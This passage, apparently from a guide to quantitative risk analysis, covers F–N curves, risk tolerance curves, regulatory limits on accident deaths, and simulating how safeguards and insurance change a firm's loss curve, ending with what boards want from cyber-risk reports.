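Engineers plot deaths on an F–N curve, which shows the yearly probability of exceeding each number of deaths. Both axes are usually logarithmic because the probabilities and death tolls can each span several powers of ten. On these axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line. The US Army Corps of Engineers' software adds a shaded 90% interval and a dotted line for tolerable risk. It can plot either total deaths or excess deaths, which are those a dam's failure adds to the deaths the same flood would have caused anyway.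 Even if the dam holds, opening a spillway in a major flood can harm people downstream. An owner deciding whether to strengthen the dam needs the excess figure, while residents planning an evacuation need the total.

An F–N curve cannot show whether a safeguard is worth its price, and it omits injuries and damage. It also may not rank two safeguards by the deaths they prevent. If one mainly prevents small accidents and the other mainly prevents large ones, their curves cross, and choosing between them requires judging how much worse a large accident is.

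Multi-attribute utility, a method from decision analysis, makes that view explicit. Analysts ask decision-makers to choose between combinations of outcomes and fit a function to their answers. For example, with money M in millions of dollars and N deaths, the total harm might be

M + 14.2 × N^1.1.

Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.1 before multiplying by $14.2 million allows for the view that mass death is worse than the same number of separate deaths. One death still counts as $14.2 million, but 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about $28 billion instead of $14.2 billion. No wage data can support the choice of exponent, and increasing it to 1.2 doubles the figure again, to about $57 billion.

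The common unit can be a chance of death instead of money. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* uses this unit to express the burden of medical treatment. If a patient would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics and values small risks of death at $20 million a life, the antibiotics are equivalent, for that patient, to a five-in-a-million chance of dying. This conversion still requires a dollar value per life.

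For irreversible outcomes, a firm or regulator can set a hard limit on the probability and refuse to trade it against money. This avoids pricing extinction, but someone still has to choose the limit, and a firm already below it has no reason under this rule to reduce the risk further. A limit of 0.1% a year still allows a 9.5% chance over a century, and ten companies that each stay just within that limit create a combined risk of about 1% a year if their risks are independent.

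### Why refusing a price does not remove it

Defenders of a common unit argue that every safety budget implies a price per life. The $5 million safeguard in the earlier example halves a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths, so it prevents half an expected death a year, at $10 million per death prevented. A firm that rejects it as too expensive has valued a life at less than $10 million, even if it never discussed the question. Without a stated price, the same firm might spend $30 million per expected death prevented in one division and refuse to spend $3 million in another. It could save more lives for the same money by moving some of the first division's budget to the second.

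This argument is strong when each person's risk is small and the harm is limited, because people make similar trade-offs when they choose jobs or buy safer cars. It is much weaker for extinction, where the price depends mostly on untestable assumptions about utility. A single price can also obscure who bears the risk and who benefits.

Analysts can show the trade-off without insisting on one price. They can keep deaths and money separate throughout the simulation and convert deaths to dollars only when comparing options, using high and low values as the Transportation Department recommends. Reporting the break-even price, $10 million in this case, lets people who reject the official figure apply their own. For an irreversible outcome, the report should also give the probability, so that readers can judge it without accepting any conversion.

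## Drawing a risk tolerance curve and comparing it with the loss curve

Executives have to decide how much risk the firm should accept, because the loss curve does not show this. A risk tolerance curve records their decision on the same axes as the loss curve, so a manager can see where the risk is too high.

### Asking executives where they would stop

Hubbard and Seiersen draw the curve in a meeting that usually takes about 90 minutes. In their sample conversation, the executive would rather accept no risk, and the analyst replies that the company already accepts risks it could pay to reduce. The executive then accepts a 10% chance per year of losing more than $5 million, but not a 20% chance. For larger losses, the executive rejects a 1% chance of losing $50 million or more but might accept a 1% chance of losing $25 million or more. After collecting three or four such points, the analyst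 connects them and returns the curve for approval.

Those answers are still rough, because the limit of someone who accepts 10% and refuses 20% could be anywhere in between. To narrow it down, an analyst could ask about 15%, then 12% or 17% depending on the answer, and do the same for each loss amount.

The finished tolerance curve must never rise as losses grow. Suppose an executive accepts a 5% chance of losing more than $20 million in a year and an 8% chance of losing more than $50 million. Any loss above $50 million is also above $20 million, so a firm that meets the 5% limit has at most a 5% chance of losing more than $50 million. The 8% limit therefore has no effect, and the analyst should ask what the executive meant.

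Executives also need to know which period and which part of the business the question covers. In *How Cyber Resilience Tolerates Losses Within Limits*, a post for a cyber insurer, Brown asks readers whether they could live with a 34% chance of losing $20 million or more over three years. If the years are independent and equally risky, that is about 13% a year. An executive who mistook 34% for the annual figure would be agreeing to a 71% chance over the three years.

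Hubbard and Seiersen say senior managers easily understand the exercise, even when colleagues predicted they would not. But *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences*, written for actuaries, calls the process "neither simple nor brief", partly because executives often mean different things by risk. The framing of the question may also matter. In *Risk Taking over Gains and Losses*, Wehrung asked oil executives for the lowest price at which their firm should sell its share in a hypothetical exploration venture. When the venture could only lose money, they were more inclined to seek risk than to avoid it. Tolerance questions mention only losses, so executives may accept more risk when answering them than when asked what the firm would have left.

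### Who sets the limits, and what can anchor them

Hubbard and Seiersen want the answers to come from managers senior enough to set policy on how much risk the organisation accepts. *Risk Appetite* gives oversight to the board of directors. It also distinguishes risk appetite, the level of risk that management considers acceptable in pursuing its goals, from risk tolerance, the variation from expected returns that management will accept. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

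Even a board may not share its shareholders' preferences, since people who spread their savings over many companies can tolerate more risk in each one than executives whose careers depend on a single firm. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes one proposed solution, the "subscription model", in which the firm declares its attitude to risk, perhaps in its charter, and anyone who buys its shares or works there accepts it.

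Financial facts can make the questions less abstract. WTW's *a conversation about risk should start with a question about tolerance* (2021), an insurance broker's article, takes a tolerance of 2% for losing $100 million and considers how such a loss would affect the company's figures. It might, for example, cut earnings per share by 5%. Debt covenants, the conditions lenders attach to loans, can supply another loss amount to consider. Suppose a firm owes $600 million, earns $250 million a year and has a covenant requiring it to keep its debt below three times its earnings. A $50 million loss would reduce earnings to $200 million and breach the covenant.

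Brown argues that a finance chief who chooses an insurance limit has already answered part of the tolerance question, because the firm must pay for any loss above that limit itself. In *From Measurement to Management*, Freund (2024) analyzes a company with revenue of $4.49 billion. Its threshold is about 0.1% of revenue, or $5 million, and its insurance covers losses between $5 million and $50 million. The company has a 1% chance per year of losing more than about $80 million. If it lost $80 million, it would have to pay $35 million itself, made up of the first $5 million and the $30 million above the insurance limit.

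Insurers tie their limits to capital. Clark, who founded the catastrophe-modelling company AIR, writes that insurers base most of their formal tolerances on the 100-year and 250-year losses, the points on the curve at annual probabilities of 1% and 0.4%. Rating agencies and regulators watch the 100-year figure too. For most other firms, anchors fix only the loss amounts. A firm can tell from a covenant that losing $50 million would hurt, but not whether a 1% or a 5% chance of that loss is acceptable.

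### The three-risk firm against its limits

Suppose the executives of the three-risk firm have given four points.

| Loss in a year | Highest probability accepted | Firm's probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| Over $10 million | 10% | 7% | Yes |
| Over $100 million | 1% | 1.5% | No |
| Over $500 million | 0.1% | 0.13% | No |

The firm's chance of small losses is lower than its executives would tolerate, and its chance of large losses is higher. Where the two curves cross depends on how the analyst joined the points on the tolerance curve. With straight lines on logarithmic axes, they cross at about $20 million, and with straight lines on ordinary axes, at a little over $90 million. The firm has about a 4% chance of losing more than $30 million, which is above the 3.3% limit from the first method but below the 8% limit from the second.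 An analyst who needs to know whether that chance is acceptable should ask the executives what chance of losing more than $30 million they would tolerate.

ISACA's article on loss curves recommends that leaders mitigate, transfer or avoid the risk when the loss curve crosses the tolerance curve. Leaders can see which risk to work on from each risk's separate curve, but not from the crossing alone. C has a 1% chance of costing more than $100 million and a 0.1% chance of costing more than $500 million, so it uses up both limits by itself. Even if the firm eliminated A and B, it would only just comply, so it has to reduce C to gain any margin.

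A narrow breach may also come from the model. In a simulation of 10,000 years, about 13 should have losses above $500 million, but the count could easily be 10, which would put the firm exactly on its limit. More trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on the distribution chosen for A's losses. If the analyst had used the PERT distribution with a maximum of $100 million, the chances of exceeding $10 million, $100 million and $500 million would have been about 9.9%, 1.0% and 0.10%. The firm would have been almost exactly on all three limits, even though its actual risks were the same.

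Checking the three risks one at a time would have missed the problem, because none of them exceeds a limit at any of the four amounts, although C only just passes at the last two. The problem gets worse as the number of risks grows. Ten independent risks, each with a 0.9% chance of costing more than $100 million in a given year, all meet a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one of them exceeds $100 million is 8.6%. A firm has to compare its tolerance with the total loss from all its risks, or divide the tolerance among them.

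### When two curves cross

If one loss curve lies below another everywhere, the choice between them is easy. In the language of decision theory, loss Y has first-order stochastic dominance over loss X if

P(Y > x) ≥ P(X > x) for every x,

with a strict inequality for at least one x. Because these are losses, the dominant one is worse. Let D(x) measure how bad it is to lose x. For any smooth D that rises with x, the expected harm is

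E[D(L)] = D(0) + ∫₀^∞ D′(x) P(L > x) dx.

Since D′(x) is never negative, lowering the curve cannot increase the expected harm. Two executives who disagree about how much worse a $100 million loss is than a $10 million loss will still both prefer the lower curve. Hubbard and Seiersen use the same term when a firm is within its limits, saying that its tolerance curve "dominates" its loss curve.

When two loss curves cross, neither risk is worse at every loss size. A is more likely than C to cost over $10 million (5% against 1.98%) but less likely to cost over $100 million (0.5% against 1%). C has the higher expected annual loss, but a firm that $10 million would bankrupt should worry more about A. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) notes that whole curves are hard to compare, which is why insurers and banks condense them into one or a few numbers. Different ways of condensing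 them can rank the same two curves in opposite orders.

A tolerance curve sorts loss curves into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it does not give a firm a rule for choosing between two that both pass or both fail.

### Limit lines for deaths

Engineers and regulators have long used tolerance curves for accidents that kill people. An F–N criterion line usually has the form

C(n) = C/n^α,

where C(n) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes the two main choices. The base point C is the limit for one death, and the slope α sets how quickly the limit falls as the death toll rises. On logarithmic axes the line is straight.

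Shortly before 2011, *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* gave the Dutch line for hazardous installations as 0.001/n² a year, where n is the minimum number of deaths. The line allowed accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. The government had devised it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to large chemical sites. It was a reference value, so local authorities could permit a plant that exceeded it if they gave proper reasons. They also had to justify increases in risk below the line.

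For dams, the US Army Corps of Engineers' software plots the agency's own limit by default and offers an Australian alternative. It also compares the average number of deaths per year with a limit of 0.001. The structure described earlier averages 0.0012, slightly above that limit.

British practice uses two limits instead of one. According to the consultancy Risktec, risks above the upper limit are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and risks below the lower limit need no further reduction. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies this approach to chemical sites. If an operator can show that the risk to society is broadly acceptable, following established good practice can be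 enough.

The public should be consulted on a plant's risk tolerance because the people who live beside it bear the risk but don't attend the meeting where the tolerance is set. HSE received over 150 responses to the draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and reports that respondents identified no area where the proposed limits would cause difficulties. Stelling and colleagues grade AI developers partly on whether they consulted the public or regulators about their risk tolerance.

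Regulators, like the three-risk firm, have the problem of adding up risks. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood risks, discusses a limit on transporting dangerous goods that applied to each kilometre of a route. Suppose every kilometre of one 25-kilometre route just meets the limit, while another route of the same length has one kilometre that exceeds it fivefold and little risk on the rest. The rule approves the first route and rejects the second, although the second is safer overall. Jongejan would set a national limit and divide it among routes, ideally according to the cost of reducing risk on each.

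Risks are harder to add up when they share a cause. In the Dutch flood of 1953, the sea broke through dikes in about ten of today's separately protected areas at once. Suppose two areas have the same flood risk, exactly on a tolerance line with a slope of 2, which allows a quarter of the probability for twice as many deaths. If the areas never flood together, the chance of that many deaths doubles, so the pair has twice the probability the line allows. If they always flood together, the death toll doubles and the probability stays the same, which is four times what the line allows for that toll.

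### Evans and Verlander's objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that FN-criterion lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the proof with two systems and the line 1/n. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and the other has 0.01 a year, each killing 100. Both touch the line exactly, so both are just tolerable.

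If a regulator treats the two systems as one and adds their allowances, the limit becomes 2/n. Accidents with at least 10 deaths then have a combined frequency of 0.11, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2. At 100 deaths the figure is 50%. The combined system therefore seems to be well below its limit, although each part was at its own. Its operator could raise both accident frequencies by 80% and still comply, while two separate operators who did the same would both break the limit. Keeping the limit at 1/n doesn't solve the problem, because the combined system then exceeds it by 10%.

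The cause is that the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most, and ignores the rest. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, shows how much this can hide. Take the line 0.01/n. A system with a single possible accident that touches the line causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever the size of the accident. If a curve instead touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000, the expected deaths are

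0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075.

The second system kills 7.5 times as many people on average, and both are just tolerable.

Jongejan reaches a similar conclusion from one decision-maker's preferences. Suppose a plant is just acceptable with a 1% chance of killing 10 people and a 0.01% chance of killing 100. If engineers eliminate the larger accident, the decision-maker should be willing to accept a higher chance of the smaller one. Someone who measures harm by the square of the number of deaths would accept a 2% chance of killing 10. But the tolerance line still limits the chance of 10 or more deaths to 1.01%, which would be right only if 100 deaths were no worse than 10.

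Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which means giving every accident a harm score and reducing the average. This uses the whole curve, and the scores of separate systems can be added together. But someone has to choose the scores, and a steep criterion line can imply strange ones. Høj calculates that if a single death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 implies a harm of 7 trillion francs for an accident that kills 1,000. A slope of 3 implies 7,000 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. He prefers to estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents and count them explicitly.

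Defenders of the lines mostly accept the theoretical objections but defend the lines on practical grounds. Jongejan accepts that a formal link with expected utility is unlikely, but considers the lines useful for roughly balancing the risk of disasters against the cost of preventing them. A full cost-benefit analysis for every plant would be slow and expensive, and the social effects of a large accident are hard to express in money. This defence is stronger for a reference value, which officials can overrule if they give reasons, than for a legal limit.

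The requirement that tolerable risks stay tolerable when combined is also less compelling for a company than for a regulator. A firm with $150 million of capital can survive either of two $100 million losses but not both, so it may reasonably accept either risk alone but refuse to take on both. The complaint that the test ignores most of the curve still applies to firms.

A utility function for money would avoid that problem. Decision analysts often use one with a single parameter R, which they confusingly call the firm's risk tolerance. Smith cites interviews in which top executives' answers typically put R at about one-sixth of the firm's book equity. For a firm with $600 million of equity, R would be $100 million, and the most it should pay to remove a probability p of losing x is

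R × ln(1 + p(e^(x/R) − 1)).

Removing a 1% chance of losing $100 million would be worth $1.7 million, and removing a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million would be worth about $13.8 million. The three-risk firm's tolerance curve treats both risks as just acceptable. If executives would pay eight times as much to remove the second, the curve they drew doesn't match their preferences, and the analyst could ask them about the difference.

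### Preference or description

The method assumes that executives set their tolerance before looking at the risk, but in practice the loss curve can influence the tolerance they choose. Freund suggests showing executives a list of possible thresholds, each with the probability of exceeding it on the company's current curve. In his example, the average loss is $8.56 million, well above the $5 million threshold. He concludes that if the company does not want to spend more on security, it chose the wrong threshold and should pick another. A company following that rule would not remain above its tolerance for long, because it would either spend more to reduce the risk or change the threshold.

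Regulators can also fit a limit to the existing risk. Jongejan illustrates a national limit for moving dangerous goods by road by drawing the line that just touches the estimated Dutch curve, 1.5/n² a year, so present risks automatically meet it. He bases this on the controversial idea that society has already found a reasonable balance through trial and error, and considers the result useful mainly for spotting outliers and starting debate. A line fitted this way can fall at almost any level. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* estimates flood risk for each Dutch dike ring, an area enclosed by its own flood defences. The South Holland ring would just meet a line of 103/n², about 100,000 times as high as the line for a chemical plant. Few people asked in advance would have named such different limits, even though a populous region is not comparable with one plant.

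Changing a tolerance after seeing the result can be reasonable. Some executives tell Hubbard and Seiersen that how much risk they would accept depends on the cost of avoiding it, and the two are willing to draw a separate curve for each level of spending. Brown goes further, arguing that a company can only discover its tolerance by comparing the costs and effects of different strategies. An executive who chooses 1% before knowing those costs is partly guessing.

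The three-risk firm could raise its last two limits to 1.5% and 0.15% and comply without reducing any risk. The change would reflect a greater ability to absorb losses if the firm had raised new capital, but if its executives simply disliked the result, the tolerance curve would no longer constrain them. Outsiders can more easily tell which happened if the executives set the limits and sign a dated copy before they see the loss curve. When the firm exceeds a limit that it cannot afford to meet, it can leave the limit unchanged and record the reasons for the exception, as Dutch authorities had to do.

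## Valuing safeguards by how far they move the curve

The three-risk firm is above its limits for losses over $100 million and over $500 million, so its managers need to know which safeguards would bring the curve down. To find out, an analyst can simulate the year's losses twice, without a safeguard to get the inherent curve and with it to get the residual curve. Mullins, in *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, reproduces a model by Hubbard and Seiersen that plots both curves beside the tolerance curve. In that model, inherent risk means risk without any safeguards. Few experts could estimate that, because nearly every loss they know of happened to a firm with some protection. It is usually better to use the firm's current state as the baseline.

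### Running the same years twice

The runs with and without the safeguard should use the same random numbers. Without the safeguard, A happens in any simulated year whose random number for A is below 0.10. A safeguard that halves A's probability lowers that threshold to 0.05. A year with the number 0.03 has an event in both runs, while a year with 0.07 has one only in the run without the safeguard. When A happens in both runs, the loss should be the same in both. The program therefore has to draw a loss size for every risk in every year, even if the event doesn't happen, or one avoided event would shift all the random numbers after it.

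If the two runs use separate random numbers, one may have higher losses by chance, and the analyst could mistake the difference for an effect of the safeguard. Halving A's probability saves about $1.3 million a year on average. In runs of 10,000 years, the typical error in that estimate is about $0.6 million with separate numbers and $0.16 million with shared ones.

The analyst then compares the expected annual loss, the loss at a chosen exceedance probability and the fit with the tolerance curve. The expected losses also give the return on the control:

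return = (reduction in expected annual loss − annual cost) / annual cost.

### Two safeguards for the three-risk firm

Suppose the firm can halve the probability of A for $0.5 million a year and the probability of C for $1 million a year.

| | Neither | Halve A | Halve C | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | – | $0.5m | $1.0m | $1.5m |
| Expected annual loss | $6.4m | $5.0m | $4.8m | $3.4m |
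| Reduction in expected loss | – | $1.33m | $1.61m | $2.94m |
| Return | – | 166% | 61% | 96% |
| Loss that the year has a 1% chance of exceeding | $145m | $125m | $100m | $75m |
| Chance of losing over $100m (limit 1%) | 1.5% | 1.25% | 1.0% | 0.75% |
| Chance of losing over $500m (limit 0.1%) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.06% |

The firm should buy both safeguards if it can afford them, because each saves more than it costs. If it can afford only one and could comfortably survive any of these losses, it should buy the safeguard against A, which has the better return and saves $0.8 million a year after its cost, compared with $0.6 million for the safeguard against C. But this firm's executives have said that a 1.25% chance of losing over $100 million is too high. They should therefore buy the safeguard against C, which does more to bring the firm within its tolerance curve, and accept about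 $0.2 million a year less in average net savings.

Halving C leaves no margin, however. The chance that A or C alone exceeds $100 million falls to just under 1%, but years in which smaller losses add up to more than $100 million bring the total to about 1.01%. The 0.01-point difference from the 1% limit is too small to base a decision on, but a firm that wanted to be safely inside the limit would also need the second safeguard.

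The return is also a poor way to rank safeguards of different sizes. A $1,000 lock that saves $10,000 a year returns 900%, but it saves the firm far less than either safeguard in the table.

A safeguard with a positive simple return can still lose money after discounting if the firm pays most of the cost at the start. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) considers an email filter that costs $700,000 up front and $100,000 a year for three years. For a consultancy that would save $400,000 a year, the simple return is 20%, but at a discount rate of 15% the purchase loses about $15,000 in today's money because the savings arrive later than most of the costs. For a bank with an expected annual loss of $850,000, the filter would save $567,000 a year and gain $366,000 on the same basis. The paper also gives the bank a first-year return of 21%, but it subtracts the $700,000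 from the whole expected loss. Subtracting it from the $567,000 reduction instead gives a return of −19%.

They also suggest a ceiling from the Gordon–Loeb model, which implies that a firm should rarely spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. The bank's filter is worth buying even though it slightly exceeds that ceiling over three years. The ceiling also depends only on expected loss, so it doesn't account for a firm's reason to pay extra to avoid a ruinous year.

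### Cutting frequency, cutting size and buying insurance

A safeguard's effect on the curve depends on whether it reduces the probability of a loss or its size. For a risk that happens at most once a year, with probability p and loss X, the curve's height at amount x is p × P(X > x). Halving p halves the height at every amount but doesn't move the curve's right-hand end. Dividing every loss by ten shifts the curve left by one power of ten on a logarithmic axis, without changing the chance that some loss occurs.

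Cydea, a cyber risk firm, compares two safeguards for a risk with a 10% yearly probability and a 90% interval for the loss of £100,000 to £1 million. One safeguard cuts the probability to 5%, and the other cuts the interval to £10,000 to £100,000. Cydea prefers the first because only it brings the curve within the firm's example tolerance, which sets a low limit on the chance of small losses. But if losses are lognormal, the first reduces the expected annual loss by about £20,000 and leaves a 4.75% yearly chance of losing over £100,000, while the second reduces it by about £36,000 and leaves a 0.5% chance. If they cost the same, most firms would surely want the second, and a tolerance curve that rules it out probably needs to be reconsidered.

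Insurance changes who pays. Suppose a policy has a deductible d, which the firm pays itself, and then covers up to a limit m per event. If R is the part of the loss X that stays with the firm, then

P(R > x) = P(X > x) if x < d, and P(X > x + m) if x ≥ d.

Insurance doesn't change the curve below the deductible. At the deductible the curve drops sharply, and beyond that it is the old curve moved left by the limit, m. Suppose the three-risk firm insures C with a $10 million deductible and a $100 million limit. The yearly probability that C costs the firm more than $100 million falls from 1% to 0.48%, because the whole loss must now exceed $200 million. The firm's total chance of losing over $100 million falls to just under 1%. A higher limit would make losses that large less likely, but halving the deductible would not.

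The policy would pay out about $1.4 million a year on average. Insurers also have to cover their own costs, so the premium might be $2 million, a return of about −29%. Buying the policy could still be sensible, because the firm is paying to avoid years it might not survive. The curve will look too good if the analyst leaves out the annual premium or the chance that the insurer disputes a claim. A loss can also exceed the policy's limit. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), a cyber insurer's review of its own claims, the largest business interruption claim reached the policy's $5 million limit, and At-Bay thinks the true cost was probably much higher.

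### Why safeguards do not add up

The firm can add the savings from the safeguards against A and C because they act on different risks. Two safeguards against the same risk usually overlap. Suppose the firm has halved C's probability to 1% and can halve it again for another $1 million. The second safeguard saves only $0.8 million, so its return is −19%, although it would have returned 61% if the firm had bought it first.

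Even this assumes that the second safeguard stops half of the attacks that get past the first. If both stop the same attacks, the second adds no protection, and if each stops exactly the attacks the other misses, together they eliminate the risk. The analyst should therefore ask the expert how much the second would help once the first is in place.

The FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) extends FAIR to handle such dependencies. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* divides safeguards into those that directly affect the frequency or size of losses, those that keep other safeguards working, such as audits and patching, and those that improve decisions, such as training. Within the first group, safeguards that prevent losses have an OR relationship, since any one of them can stop an attack. If two of them each miss 20% of attacks, and their failures are independent, together they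 miss 4%. Detection has an AND relationship, since the firm must log the activity, somebody must review the log, and the reviewer must recognise what is wrong. If each step works 80% of the time, detection works 51% of the time.

FAIR-CAM also allows for lapses. If a safeguard fails f times a year and each lapse lasts d days, the chance that it is working on a given day is

reliability = (1 − f/365)ᵈ.

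In the FAIR Institute's example, a firewall protects a web application that would otherwise face a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million breach. The firewall stops every attack when it works, but it lapses twice a year for 45 days, so its reliability is about 78%. It cuts the chance of a breach to roughly 2% and is worth about $800,000 a year. Weekly checks would shorten the average lapse to about 3.5 days and raise reliability to 98%. By the same calculation, that would save the firm another $200,000 a year without new technology.

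The formal standard, the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), adds coverage, which is the share of the firm's assets that a safeguard protects. A tool that stops 90% of the attacks it faces, covers 80% of computers and works 95% of the time would stop about 68% of attacks aimed at random computers on random days.

Attackers, however, can seek out the unprotected fifth of the computers, and if they probe a website every day, they will find every lapse. The FAIR Institute accepts that assets facing frequent attacks can tolerate fewer lapses. NetDiligence, which studies cyber insurance claims, reports that attackers increasingly switch off security software early in an attack, so a safeguard's record on ordinary days may overstate how well it will work during an attack.

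### Do security controls reduce losses?

All these calculations need an estimate of how well a safeguard works, and the evidence is weak. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* (2021), a review of empirical research on cyber risk, found that simple comparisons can make security look harmful, because higher spending or more software updates can go along with more break-ins. This is probably because firms with more to protect both spend more and attract more attacks. In 2025, for example, At-Bay's policyholders with revenue of $100 million to $500 million made claims 6.7 times as often as those with revenue under $25 million. Larger firms can usually afford more security staff, so an analyst who ignored size could wrongly conclude that security staff cause claims. When studies accounted for threat and exposure, Woods and Böhme found that security explained an important part of the differences between firms,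 but they could not say which measures reduce harm.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) tried again with 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. The measures that consistently came out as most effective were reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unused ports, and installing security patches quickly. The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, were much less consistent. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that firms using multi-factor authentication were only about 31% less likely to make a claim.

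Some of that gap may come from firms that protect only some of their accounts. The groups also differ in other ways. Another study in the review found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does nothing to help a firm recover its data, so the lower rate is probably because firms that use it are better run. That could also explain its apparent effect on claims, since none of the 18 studies was a randomised trial.

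Newer claims studies look more closely at how firms use their safeguards. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Each 25% increase in the share of computers running endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches for signs of an attack, was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than weaker versions. These are correlations too. Comparing firms with and without multi-factor authentication is also becoming harder, because nearly every firm now has some form of it, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), an article on the same research.

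The ransomware group Akira accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. According to At-Bay, 60% of Akira's victims had leading EDR products, and the only victims that escaped full encryption also had specialists monitoring their systems around the clock. The monitoring could plausibly have made the difference, since two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, but At-Bay sells such monitoring and has an interest in the finding. The 60% figure also doesn't show that EDR alone is useless. If 80% of all policyholders had EDR, for example, the victims would have had it less often than average.

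Trends over time don't settle the matter either. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from another insurer, reports that businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as five years ago, despite record security spending. Attackers also changed in that time, so losses might have been higher without the spending. Coalition's average claim fell by 19% in 2025, which the insurer credits partly to better security, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). But At-Bay's average claim reached a record high that same year.

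*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic. Over eight years, the top quarter of cyber insurers paid out, on average, a 29% smaller share of their premiums than the market did, and the paper argues that accurate pricing alone cannot explain so large a gap. Insurers that require and support good security may well have fewer claims, but the 29% cannot serve as an estimate of what security controls achieve, because the top quarter of any group does better than the average even when much of the difference is luck.

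A firm that already has strong security should expect less from the next purchase. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared 15 organisations before and after they adopted new sets of controls. The four in finance improved by only 4% to 9%, probably because regulation had already led them to install strict controls.

### How a weak estimate carries through

If a safeguard removes a share e of an expected annual loss E and costs c, its return is

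eE/c − 1,

so any percentage error in e produces the same percentage error in the savings. The following figures are for the $1 million safeguard against C.

| Cut in C's probability | Saving | Return | Firm's chance of losing over $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $0.4m | −58% | 1.4% |
| 31% | $1.0m | 0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | $1.6m | 61% | 1.0% |
| 80% | $2.6m | 158% | 0.7% |

The safeguard pays for itself if it cuts C's probability by at least 31%, but it must cut it by about 50% to bring the firm down to its limit. The two figures for multi-factor authentication, 31% and 99%, would put the return between zero and 219%. Entering a single value of 50% hides this range. It is better to ask an expert for a 90% interval for the effect and draw from it in the outer loop of a two-level simulation. If the interval is symmetrical around 50%, the average return is still 61%, but the firm has about an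 even chance of remaining above its limit.

Errors in the loss estimate matter just as much. If C's probability is really 0.5%, the return on halving it is −60%, and if it is 3.5%, the return is 182%. The return on the safeguard against A is even more sensitive to the choice of distribution. With the Pareto distribution fitted earlier, it is 200% if the analyst caps the loss at $1 billion and about 600% if the cap is $10 billion.

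Stogner and Voicu recommend testing how much each assumption changes the result, and paying for better information where it could change the decision. Suppose the safeguard against C is equally likely to cut the probability by 20% or by 80%, and the firm judges it on savings alone. If the firm buys it without knowing which, it gains an average of $0.61 million a year after the cost. If a pilot revealed the answer first, the firm would buy only if the reduction were 80%, and would gain an average of $0.79 million a year. The pilot would therefore be worth up to about $180,000 for each year the safeguard would be in use. A pilot in a few offices might supply that information if the safeguard acts on something frequent enough to count, such as staff opening test phishing emails. It could not directly measure the effect on an event expected once in 50 years.

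## Showing the results to boards and executives

Directors set the limits on loss and approve the larger budgets for safeguards, but few have built a simulation. They need to learn from the results how likely a ruinous year is, whether that probability is within their limit, how much a safeguard would lower it, and how far to trust the figures. The three-risk firm has a 1.5% chance of losing over $100 million, which is above its limit of 1%. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would lower that chance to about 1%, if the experts are right about risk C.

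### What boards say they want

For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. It asked for the five metrics that best show whether a cyber strategy is reducing the firm's risk. *Recovery And Insurability* (Hinton, 2026) reports the answers of 720 chief executives and board members. Half chose compliance audits and the effectiveness of controls, 47% chose business continuity and recovery time, and 43% chose financial exposure or value at risk (the loss at a chosen exceedance probability). Insurability, incident trends and security maturity scores each got 42%.

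Boards therefore seem to want money figures alongside other measures, with no sign that they want a loss curve most of all. A slightly smaller share of security leaders, 38%, chose financial exposure, although PwC worded the question differently for them. A simulation could also supply the recovery figure if it recorded days of lost operation in each simulated year.

In a survey by the insurance broker Willis, only 46% of respondents felt that their board understood whether security spending works (Recamara, 2026, *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk*). Plotting the curves with and without a safeguard on the same axes shows the board the safeguard's estimated effect on losses.

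Presenters should also expect an audience of generalists. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of American public companies. It found that 27% rated specialised expertise, such as cyber security or AI, as very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

### Five displays of the same risk

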